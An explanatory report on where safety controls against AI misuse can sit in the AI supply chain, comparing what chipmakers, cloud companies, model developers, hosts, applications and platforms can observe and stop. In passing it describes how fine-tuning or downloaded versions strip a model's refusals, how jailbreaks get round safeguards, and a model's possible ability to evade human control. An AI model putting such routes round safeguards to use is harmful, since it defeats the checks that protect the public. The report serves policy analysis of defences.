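# Where to place safety controls in the AI supply chain

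## What are the layers of the AI supply chain, and what can each of them see and stop?

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components that contribute to building, serving and using an AI system. For example, a hospital may buy a chatbot for its patients from a software firm, which pays a model developer for the answers. The developer may rent computers whose chips one company designed and another manufactured. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 and found links among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after filtering out those that rarely appear. These counts miss private deals. The paper calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream.

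A safety control is a technical, contractual or legal measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Examples include export licences for chips, filters on a chatbot's answers, and identity checks at chemical suppliers. All three could apply to the same harm, such as someone using AI to make a poison, but they are operated by different companies that know very different things about what is going on.

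### Weights, training and inference

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed during inference, and the machine computes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

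A base model is a general-purpose trained model that others adapt or build on. Its developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and offer a model API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. The customer never holds the weights. The developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. This choice matters because anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model.

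### From chips to users

Writers divide the chain in different ways. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (another name for base models) and applications. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, lists seven, adding users and the platforms through which AI outputs reach the world. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) combines data and models in one layer but gives deployment its own. For placing controls, it helps to divide the chain further, separating training a model from adapting it, serving it and distributing its weights.

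The makers of chips and of chipmaking machines are furthest upstream. ASML builds the lithography equipment, companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. These firms know who their buyers are and how much each one orders, but they cannot see what a buyer computes, and the same chip can run a climate model or a weapons program. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud come next and rent out computing capacity. They bill by use, so they already measure each account's computing hours and energy. *Mapping AI Policy* compares their power to cut off a customer to a bank's power to freeze an account. Looking inside a customer's job is more delicate because it could expose trade secrets.

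Data suppliers collect, sell or label training material. They know what is in a dataset but little about what the model will later do. Base-model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral) choose which of this material to use, train the model, test it, teach it to refuse some requests and decide whether to release the weights. Other organisations may then fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals.

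Either the developer, through its API, or an inference host then runs the model for customers. An inference host is a company that runs models, its own or other people's, on its hardware. Running the model is the first point in the chain where a company handles customers' requests. Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, the main hub, handle uploads and downloads but not prompts.

Applications put a model to a particular use, such as helping programmers write code (Cursor) or screening job applicants (HireVue). Some applications are agents, which take actions such as browsing or buying without a person approving every step. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model into the product, knows what the product is for and often who is using it. The next layer is platforms that may have nothing to do with AI, such as payment services, online shops, social media and laboratory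 suppliers. *Mapping AI Policy* calls these platforms the last major chokepoint (a point that most activity must pass through and that few organisations control) before harm occurs, since a bioweapon needs ingredients and an influence campaign needs an audience. It also acknowledges that a platform often cannot tell whether AI was involved in a transaction. Users are the final layer. They know their own purposes, but the law usually reaches them only after they have acted.

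### Roles and companies

A layer is a role, and one company may fill several. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers them to the public in the Gemini app. Hugging Face distributes weights and offers inference, and since February 2026 it has employed the founding team of the most widely used program for running models at home.

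A legal duty on "cloud providers" would apply to Google when it rents out servers but not when it trains Gemini, while a duty on "Google" would miss every other firm that does the same jobs. A company with several roles also does not necessarily combine what it learns in each, and its customers may pay it to keep that information separate, as the Amazon case below shows.

Many downstream organisations do not know who fills the roles above them. In work by Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The workshop's survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

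### One request by four routes

Suppose someone asks a model to find a way into a company's payroll server. A security tester hired by the company and a thief could type exactly the same words. The harm is context-dependent, meaning that it can be recognised only by knowing who is using the output and for what. The route the request takes determines what anyone can know about the person and who could refuse.

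**The developer's own API.** Each request carries a key that belongs to an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found from the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS that all four tie requests to an authenticated account. Authentication is less than a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which is a duty to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before supplying it. The developer's systems also process the text. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90 at its standard tier, though OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of content storage. The model can therefore decline a request, a safeguard classifier (a separate model that screens requests or outputs) can block the exchange, and staff can suspend the account or withdraw the model.

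A developer can withdraw a model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could see a user's account and text, but neither reliably showed the user's nationality. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls.

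When a person uses an application built on the API, the account belongs to the application's maker, and the model's developer may know nothing about that person. Relays have a similar effect. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) catalogued 513 open-source projects for freeloading on model services, with 1,588 paths into 64 services. When such a project passes a request along, the account used may not belong to the person who wrote the request.

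**The same model, resold by a cloud company.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts the developer can't access, so the developer can't see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS knows who holds each customer account. The model's trained refusals still work, the developer's use policy still binds the customer by contract, and AWS runs its own abuse detection.

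The rules on who may read the text on this route have changed more than once in 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Anthropic presented this as a safety requirement for its most capable models, needed to catch new kinds of attack and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. AWS has since stopped the sharing. Under its *Data retention* rules, AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and does any human review itself, while for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 it stores nothing for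 review. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic then loosened the retention requirement for eligible enterprises after discussions with more than 100 customers. A separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, handles retention in the same way as Anthropic's direct API.

The developer keeps one control here, the ability to stop supplying its models. On 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users, and AWS posted the notice that day.

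**An open-weight model on a third-party host.** The host has its own copy of the weights, so the developer sees nothing and cannot cut off access. The host knows the account and can read the text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page shows how this route differs from the previous one within a single service. AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days when a classifier flags it on OpenAI's closed models, but exempts four models whose weights OpenAI has published. For those four, AWS may still block apparent child sexual abuse material in images, ask customers to explain themselves, and suspend those who break its terms or fail to answer. AWS is a very large host, so its practice is a poor guide to what a small one logs. A router such as OpenRouter, which puts many services behind one interface, may add another company between the person and the host.

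**An open-weight model on the user's own machine.** Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs models without any cloud service. It dates from March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov got Meta's LLaMA model working on ordinary processors by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 7 billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a common laptop. Once the model is on the user's machine, no company receives an account name or any of the request. The model may still refuse because of its training, but the user can fine-tune the refusal away or download a version in which someone else has done so.

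Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. But the ratings are based on what commercial providers do, and he treats local use as a limit on coverage, meaning the share of harmful attempts that pass through the layer where a control sits. When someone downloads a model and runs it locally, the last supplier with any view of the user is the download site, whose operator can tell that a file was downloaded but not what it was for.

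The table sets out the layers in order, with a row for each of the four serving routes.

| Layer or route | What it observes | What it can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment, design, manufacture | Buyers and quantities | Further sales | Slowly; delivered chips keep working |
| Cloud capacity | Paying account, computing hours, energy | Any job on its machines | At once |
| Data suppliers | Contents of a dataset | Use of that data in future training | Slowly; existing models keep what they learned |
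| Base-model developer | Training data, test results | Release of a model; some abilities and behaviours | Before release, then version by version |
| Adapters | Their own data and intended use | Release of their version | Before release |
| Route 1: developer's own API | Account and text | One answer, one account or the whole model | Seconds for a filter; the same day for a whole model |
| Route 2: resale by a cloud company | Cloud company: account, and text for some models. Developer: usually neither | Cloud company: a customer. Developer: supply of the model | At once for an account; the same day for a model |
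| Route 3: open weights on a third-party host | Host: account, and text if it looks. Developer: nothing | Requests on that host | At once, though the customer can go to another host |
| Route 4: open weights on the user's machine | No company observes anything | Only the model's own refusals, while they last | No outside switch |
| Weight-hosting site | Uploads and downloads | Future downloads | Quickly; existing copies stay out |
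| Applications and agents | Text, purpose, often the individual user | A feature, an action or a user | At once |
| Real-world platforms | The purchase, payment or post; rarely whether AI was involved | That transaction or post | Before completion, or by later removal |
| Users | Their own intent | Their own act | Before the act; the law usually follows it |

In the payroll server example, controls could go in several places. The developer could train its model to refuse, but this would also hinder some honest security testers. A host could ask customers to identify themselves, but the thief could switch to a host that doesn't. A bank could hold a transfer of stolen wages to an unfamiliar account, but only after the break-in. Each control would catch some thieves and miss others, and each would burden different bystanders. Given a particular harm, where in the chain should the control sit?

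## What makes one layer a better place for a control than another?

A control acts only on the attempts that reach it, so even a very accurate one can prevent little. In the payroll theft example, with invented figures, a developer's API filter stops 95% of the harmful attempts it checks, but only 60% of all attempts go through that API. The rest go to other hosts or to a model on someone's laptop, so the filter stops 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of all attempts. A bank that looks for suspicious wage payments stops only 70% of the attempts that reach it, but 90% of all attempts do, so it stops 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%.

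The developer can estimate the 95% by testing its filter, but the 60% is much harder to estimate because the developer would have to count attempts that went elsewhere. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a filter prevents.

### Displacement

A control can also reduce its own coverage. Suppose the developer tightens its filter and a third of the thieves using its API move to an open-weight host. Coverage drops from 60% to 40%, and the filter now stops 38% of all attempts. The developer would still see a 95% detection rate in its own records, along with fewer attacks, which looks like success. Displacement still does some good, because some thieves will give up and others will end up with a weaker model or more work to do.

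A model running on a laptop leaves regulators in much the same position as file sharing did. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how US law long relied on intermediaries that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material. Newer file-sharing programs often worked without any central service. Grokster, a company that distributed such a program, lost at the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observed that the loss had no practical effect on the spread or use of that kind of software.

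The easier a layer is for newcomers to enter, the more displacement a control there is likely to cause. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that where entry is easy, rules that bind only established firms may send activity to less scrupulous ones. Starting a small inference host, for example, is far easier than building an advanced chip factory. The primer expects a control that works in the short term to strengthen the incentive to evade it, even at layers that are hard to enter.

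### What a second control adds

Running both controls can stop more attempts than either alone, depending on how much their misses overlap. Out of 100 attempts, the API filter lets 43 through. If the bank's misses are independent of the filter's, the bank catches 63% of those 43, or about 27, and together the two stop about 84. If all 37 attempts the bank misses are among the filter's 43, the bank catches only 6 more, and the total is 63, the same as for the bank alone.

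It is probably optimistic to assume that the two controls fail independently. A thief who knows how to run a model at home is also more likely to know how to move money without alarming a bank. A second control is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. The bank's check depends on where the money goes, so rewording a prompt won't defeat it. Two text filters trained on similar examples would be a worse pair, even if different companies ran them at different layers.

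The burden on honest people grows too. If each control wrongly stops 1% of them, independently, the two together stop nearly 2%.

### How much context the harm needs

The filter's 95% figure holds only if the filter can recognise a harmful attempt. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model usually can't. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening malicious files or web pages. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

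Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of misuse in which the requests look harmless. Someone planning a bioweapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material.

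This problem would remain even if developers one day fixed jailbreaks, because a phisher who asks for a polite email about a deadline doesn't need a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the outputs. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. *Mapping AI Policy* similarly favours strengthening the targets of attacks over restricting what attackers can obtain, except where no defence exists, as with nuclear weapons. In the payroll case, the company could fix its server. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences also place a burden on the rest of society. For instance, everyone now has to learn that a realistic photograph may be fake.

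Some outputs are harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, but they still differ on how many harms depend on context, as phishing does. *Mapping AI Policy* sides with Narayanan and Kapoor, calling truly context-independent harms rare.

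But a model-level control can make sense even when the harm depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate imagery. They still think this broader refusal is worthwhile, and many developers have adopted it. Refusing to produce nudes reduces a model's usefulness much less than refusing to write emails would.

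Their argument has two limits. It is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to other failures such as accidents. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as particular roads, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. Work on frontier models also covers dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. The essay also dates from March 2024, and in its examples the model supplies one piece of text at a time. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context. An attacker can still divide the job among several accounts or models, but that takes more effort.

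### The cost to legitimate use

The comparison between nudes and emails can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the share of requests in some category that are malicious, *H* the expected harm from each malicious request, and *B* the value of each honest one. Blocking the whole category is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, *H* must be more than 999 times *B*. By this rule, blocking emails would not be worthwhile, but blocking detailed instructions for making a nerve agent might well be.

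*H* should include only the harm that blocking would avert. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. They and other researchers judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. The cybersecurity judgment covered models from early 2024 and needs redoing for current ones.

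Measures against misuse also hinder some legitimate use, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The paper argues that restricting what a model can do becomes easier to justify as the possible harm grows, defences at other stages weaken, and better techniques let developers target restrictions more precisely. It also calls for empirical estimates of the tradeoff, without which *p*, *H* and *B* are largely guesses.

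*Mapping AI Policy* claims that measures are blunter the further upstream they are. A limit on chip sales restricts good and bad uses alike, whereas a deployer can forbid one use of its product and allow the others. This is a good rule of thumb because precision depends on whether a company can tell one customer or use from another, and downstream companies usually can. One exception is refusing to sell chips to a known weapons laboratory, an upstream measure that burdens few honest people. Downstream measures can also be blunt. If an online shop stopped selling acetone to everyone, it would block legitimate buyers such as nail salons.

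### When nearly every alert is false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts when malicious requests are rare enough. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the honest ones. It produces 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

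| Invented case | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests in 10 million | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Same, but detection rises to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Same as the first row, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original classifier, with 100 malicious requests in 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Better detection barely helps. Fewer false alarms help more, but the largest gain comes from moving the same classifier to a place where malicious requests make up a larger share of the total. This favors putting checks at narrow points, such as the sale of an unusual chemical, provided that attackers have to pass through them. By contrast, *Mapping AI Policy* points out that large platforms handle billions of transactions, so even a low error rate affects millions of them.

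Looking at an account over time also helps. With 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, each sending two requests, the classifier would flag both requests from about 98 malicious accounts and, if its false alarms were independent, from only about 10 honest ones. False alarms won't be fully independent in practice, because a security tester whose first question looks like an attack will probably ask a second that does too. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect reviewing accounts after the fact to be far easier than building safety into the model. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. They also complained that developers had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well such monitoring worked.

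The response to an alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be real. If 1 alert in 100 is real, an alert might justify asking the customer a question, but suspending every flagged account would punish about 100 honest customers for each attacker. At five minutes each, a person would need about 840 hours to review the 10,099 alerts in the first row.

### Speed and reversibility

Human review is more accurate than an instant filter, but a thief may empty a payroll account before the review finishes. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* finds prevention more valuable when the harm is fast or cannot be undone, as with an attack on critical infrastructure or a fake video released just before an election. But acting afterwards lets lawmakers learn what actually goes wrong, which matters for a technology with so many uses.

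The choice also affects who pays. Developers initially bear the cost of preventive rules and typically pass it on to their customers. When the law applies only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss and must seek compensation. That works badly for people who cannot afford a lawyer and for large groups in which each person has lost only a little.

More errors are acceptable in a control that acts quickly and reversibly than in one whose mistakes are permanent. A host can restore a wrongly suspended account in minutes. A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they're published.

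### Few companies or many

A government can supervise ten companies more easily than ten thousand. *Mapping AI Policy* adds that firms in a concentrated industry have more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose. But choosing a layer with few companies conflicts with the need for context. Deployers often know what a user is trying to do, but there are many of them, and some lack the staff or the motive to act on what they know. The few companies that make advanced chips are easier to supervise but know almost nothing about users.

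Supervision also requires being able to observe whether a company complies. An inspector can check whether a chip shipment crossed a border or whether a developer submitted a model for review before release. Checking whether a company's internal practices match its public promises is much harder, and regulators depend on audits, investigations and whistleblowers to do it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that compute providers are useful here because they can tell whether a customer is training or running a model from non-confidential information, most of which they already have.

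Observation also affects deterrence. In another invented example, a $50 million fine with a 1% chance of detection has an expected cost of $500,000, while a $5 million fine with a 50% chance has an expected cost of $2.5 million. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity does, and infers that money spent on monitoring may deter more than higher penalties. However, a developer can meet an easily observed duty, such as passing a required test, by tuning a model to the test without making it safer.

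A layer with few companies to supervise also gives a lot of power to those companies and to whoever can give them orders. For example, a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that officials with broad authority over cloud access could use it against companies the governing party dislikes. It also cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. A rule can also create the concentration, because large firms absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

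Spreading activity across more companies has safety benefits because one developer may notice when another's system misbehaves, and one firm's mistake affects fewer people. But more competition may push developers to cut corners. The primer's clearest example of this conflict is open-weight models, which reduce the power held by a few developers but make it harder to enforce rules or keep dangerous abilities from malicious users.

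### Who should carry the duty

After comparing the layers, lawmakers still have to decide whom to hold responsible. *Mapping AI Policy* starts from the principle in tort law (the law on compensation for harm) that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

Its example shows how hard that party is to identify. A model gives plausible but false medical advice, and someone follows it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Suppose the extra training costs $2 million and a good warning system costs each deployer $5,000. Training is cheaper if 1,000 deployers give medical advice, because their warnings would cost $5 million, but with 100 deployers the warnings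 would cost only $500,000. Neither comparison accounts for doctors getting vaguer answers from the more cautious model.

The primer uses the principle as a starting point. It would hold developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and users responsible for intentional misuse. For outputs that are harmful in any context, it suggests that joint and several liability may be appropriate, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one of the responsible companies. The principle works less well for intentional misuse. The thief could prevent the payroll theft at the lowest cost, but holding him liable achieves little if nobody can find him.

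Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, took up this problem for financial wrongdoing. He asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly profit from it, but could have prevented it. He called them gatekeepers if they could disrupt the wrong by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve a fraudulent client's books. Zittrain quotes his four conditions for imposing such a duty:

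1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it. Anonymous and foreign attackers fit this well. A hospital that misuses a chatbot does not, because a court can reach it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, report that courts and legislatures have long speculated that online platforms have enough commercial reason to police bad actors, and used this to justify shielding them from liability.
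3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. This is the test of coverage and displacement. A single inference host fails it if a thief can run the same weights elsewhere.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. A bank looks like a better gatekeeper than an inference host for the payroll theft, because the thief needs somewhere to send the money. But a bank wouldn't stop a thief who wanted only the employees' personal data.

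A badly designed rule can discourage detection. In 1991 a US court cleared the online service CompuServe over an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it regarded the company as a passive conduit. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with greater responsibility for users' posts, because Prodigy screened them. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, but an inference host would face the same incentive under any rule that made it liable only for what it had chosen to inspect.

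Gatekeepers can also do different jobs. In Kraakman's terms, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone monitors a client it knows well, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. An inference host that rejects unverified accounts is a bouncer and needs to know little about its customers' work. A software firm that builds a hospital's chatbot could be a chaperone. To do the firm's job, the host would have to learn every customer's business.

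Even a well-placed gatekeeper may do the job badly. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists known flaws: gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongs, and they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. A cloud company with one very large AI customer is in a similar position.

Gatekeepers also affect one another. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, argues that their power to deter may be interdependent. The 84% in the earlier example assumed that neither company would relax its control because of the other's. If the developer relaxed its filter from 95% to 80%, and the bank relaxed its check from 70% to 50%, the two would stop about 71% of attempts, even if their misses were independent. The article proposes making gatekeepers cooperate. In the payroll case, a developer could tell banks which customers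 it had suspended for attempted theft, so the banks could watch for them trying again with another model.

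## Where do many AI products depend on the same supplier or component?

A safety control covers the most activity when it is placed at a supplier that many AI products rely on, but a failure at that supplier also affects all of those products. The map by Cen and colleagues is the broadest public attempt to find such suppliers.

### A map drawn from public documents

Cen and colleagues started with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Hugging Face. Their software searched Google for each one, month by month, with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and collected over 13,000 documents. A language model then read every document twice and recorded who supplied, funded or owned whom, along with the supporting passage. The researchers merged different names for the same organisation (DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became Google) and dropped organisations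 that appeared fewer than three times. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties between them.

Language models can invent relationships, so the researchers checked a random sample of 50 against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full and could not check four. The remaining one listed a completed deal as proposed. With one error in 46 checkable cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The check also couldn't find relationships the software had missed.

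The documents can contradict each other. In February 2026, 31 of them covered Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, a figure Nvidia's chief executive called "never a commitment". Another reported a deal of roughly $20 billion.

### Two measures of concentration

Suppose four companies sell a component, one with 70% of sales and the others with 10% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52. A monopoly scores 1, and four equal sellers would score 0.25. 1/HHI gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same score. Here it is 1.9, so by this measure the market is as concentrated as one with about two equal sellers.

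The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average gap between the shares of two sellers picked at random (the same seller can be picked twice), divided by twice the average share. In this market the average gap is 22.5 points and the average share is 25%, so the Gini is 22.5 / 50 = 0.45. Equal sellers score 0, and the score approaches 1 when one of many sellers has everything. A market with only two equal sellers also scores 0, although its customers have little choice. Its HHI of 0.5 does reflect that lack of choice.

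Cen and colleagues applied both measures to established ties between companies. A company's "share" in their results is its share of recorded ties, not of sales.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by the top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
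| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

The overall HHI is 0.020, about 72 times what it would be if 3,677 companies had equal shares. Compute and hardware is the most concentrated part by every measure, followed by models.

The researchers also ranked organisations with a method called SpringRank, which places suppliers above their customers as far as possible, even when some supply relationships form loops. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, ranked furthest upstream with a score of 1.60, followed by Groq, a chip company, and Crusoe, a cloud company. Uber and the US military were near the bottom. ASML, which sells TSMC its lithography machines, should rank above TSMC but isn't among the leaders, probably because searches starting from model providers rarely reach a supplier's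 supplier.

This bias affects all the results. Nvidia is one of the 36 starting points, so the software searched for Nvidia's deals directly but found TSMC's only while searching for other companies' deals. The searches were also run in English from San Francisco, so they probably missed much of China's industry.

Counting ties also distorts the results. The researchers count a tie once for each month in which documents report it, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which appears in 48 months, counts 48 times. TSMC ranks only eighth on one measure of how well a company connects different clusters of the hardware network, because it has few direct customers. It has 27 links outside its own cluster, compared with 165 for Nvidia and 48 for AMD, even though it manufactures chips for both.

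### Is concentration growing?

Cen and colleagues conclude that ties in the AI supply chain are becoming more concentrated, citing rises in the Gini coefficient, the top 10% share and 1/HHI between December 2022 and June 2026. The first two fell during 2023 but rose overall. But a rise in 1/HHI is evidence against their conclusion, because by the paper's definition a larger value means that ties are spread more equally.

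The three trends can still occur together. A market could start with five equal companies, where 1/HHI is 5 and the Gini is 0, and later have ten large companies with 9% each and 90 small ones sharing the remaining 10%. Its 1/HHI would then be about 12 and its Gini 0.80. Customers would have more large suppliers to choose from, even though the gap between large and small companies had widened. The map is evidence of this kind of widening gap, but not evidence that the industry depends on fewer suppliers than it did in 2022.

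The paper also treats the 1/HHI of 27.6 for models as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36, the number of starting companies. This inference is weak, because the figure will fall below 36 if the press writes far more about OpenAI than about the other 35, however many companies the search has missed.

### Shares of chips and cloud computing

Sales measure dependence better than counts of ties do. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies. It put TSMC's market share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 71% three quarters earlier (TrendForce, 2025). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%. Squaring and adding the 2026 shares gives an HHI of about 0.54, ten times the figure for compute and hardware in Cen and colleagues' map. The two figures cover different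 markets, but the gap suggests how far a count of ties can understate dependence on one factory owner.

The foundry figures include chips for phones and other products, but for AI the tightest constraint is on the most advanced production lines. TrendForce reported that demand for AI chips had kept two of TSMC's advanced generations fully booked, so a customer that lost its place would struggle to find another. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that two rivals, Intel and Samsung, brought chips of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, to market before TSMC did. It also described a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so these rivals may not have room for TSMC's customers.

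Nvidia dominates chip design. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. China depends less on Nvidia. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cited figures from the market research firm IDC that put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% in 2025 and domestic makers' share at nearly 41%. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000 chips.

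AI chips also have few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. The estimate leaves out some owners and converts different chips into a common unit using their peak speeds, which real workloads may not reach.

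The cloud market looks a little less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reported Synergy Research Group's market shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for AWS, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. Their combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The newcomers are mostly AI companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* listed SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each.

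Small changes in these shares may not be meaningful, because research firms' estimates differ. For the third quarter of 2025, another firm, Omdia, put AWS's share at 32%, while Synergy put it at 29%, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. Both firms' figures also cover all cloud services, of which Synergy attributes about a third to AI.

The cloud shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 0.13, the same as a market split evenly among seven or eight companies. But a business that splits its work between AWS and Google still depends heavily on one chip manufacturer. Both rent out Nvidia chips and chips of their own design, and TSMC makes nearly all of them.

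### When different models make the same mistake

A shared model can cause many products to fail in the same way. Researchers call this a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop variety and can lose everything to one disease. For example, ten banks might each have a fraud detector that misses 5% of fraudulent schemes. If the detectors fail independently, a scheme has almost no chance of getting past all ten. If the banks all use the same detector, each still misses 5% of schemes, but a thief who finds one of those schemes can use it against all ten.

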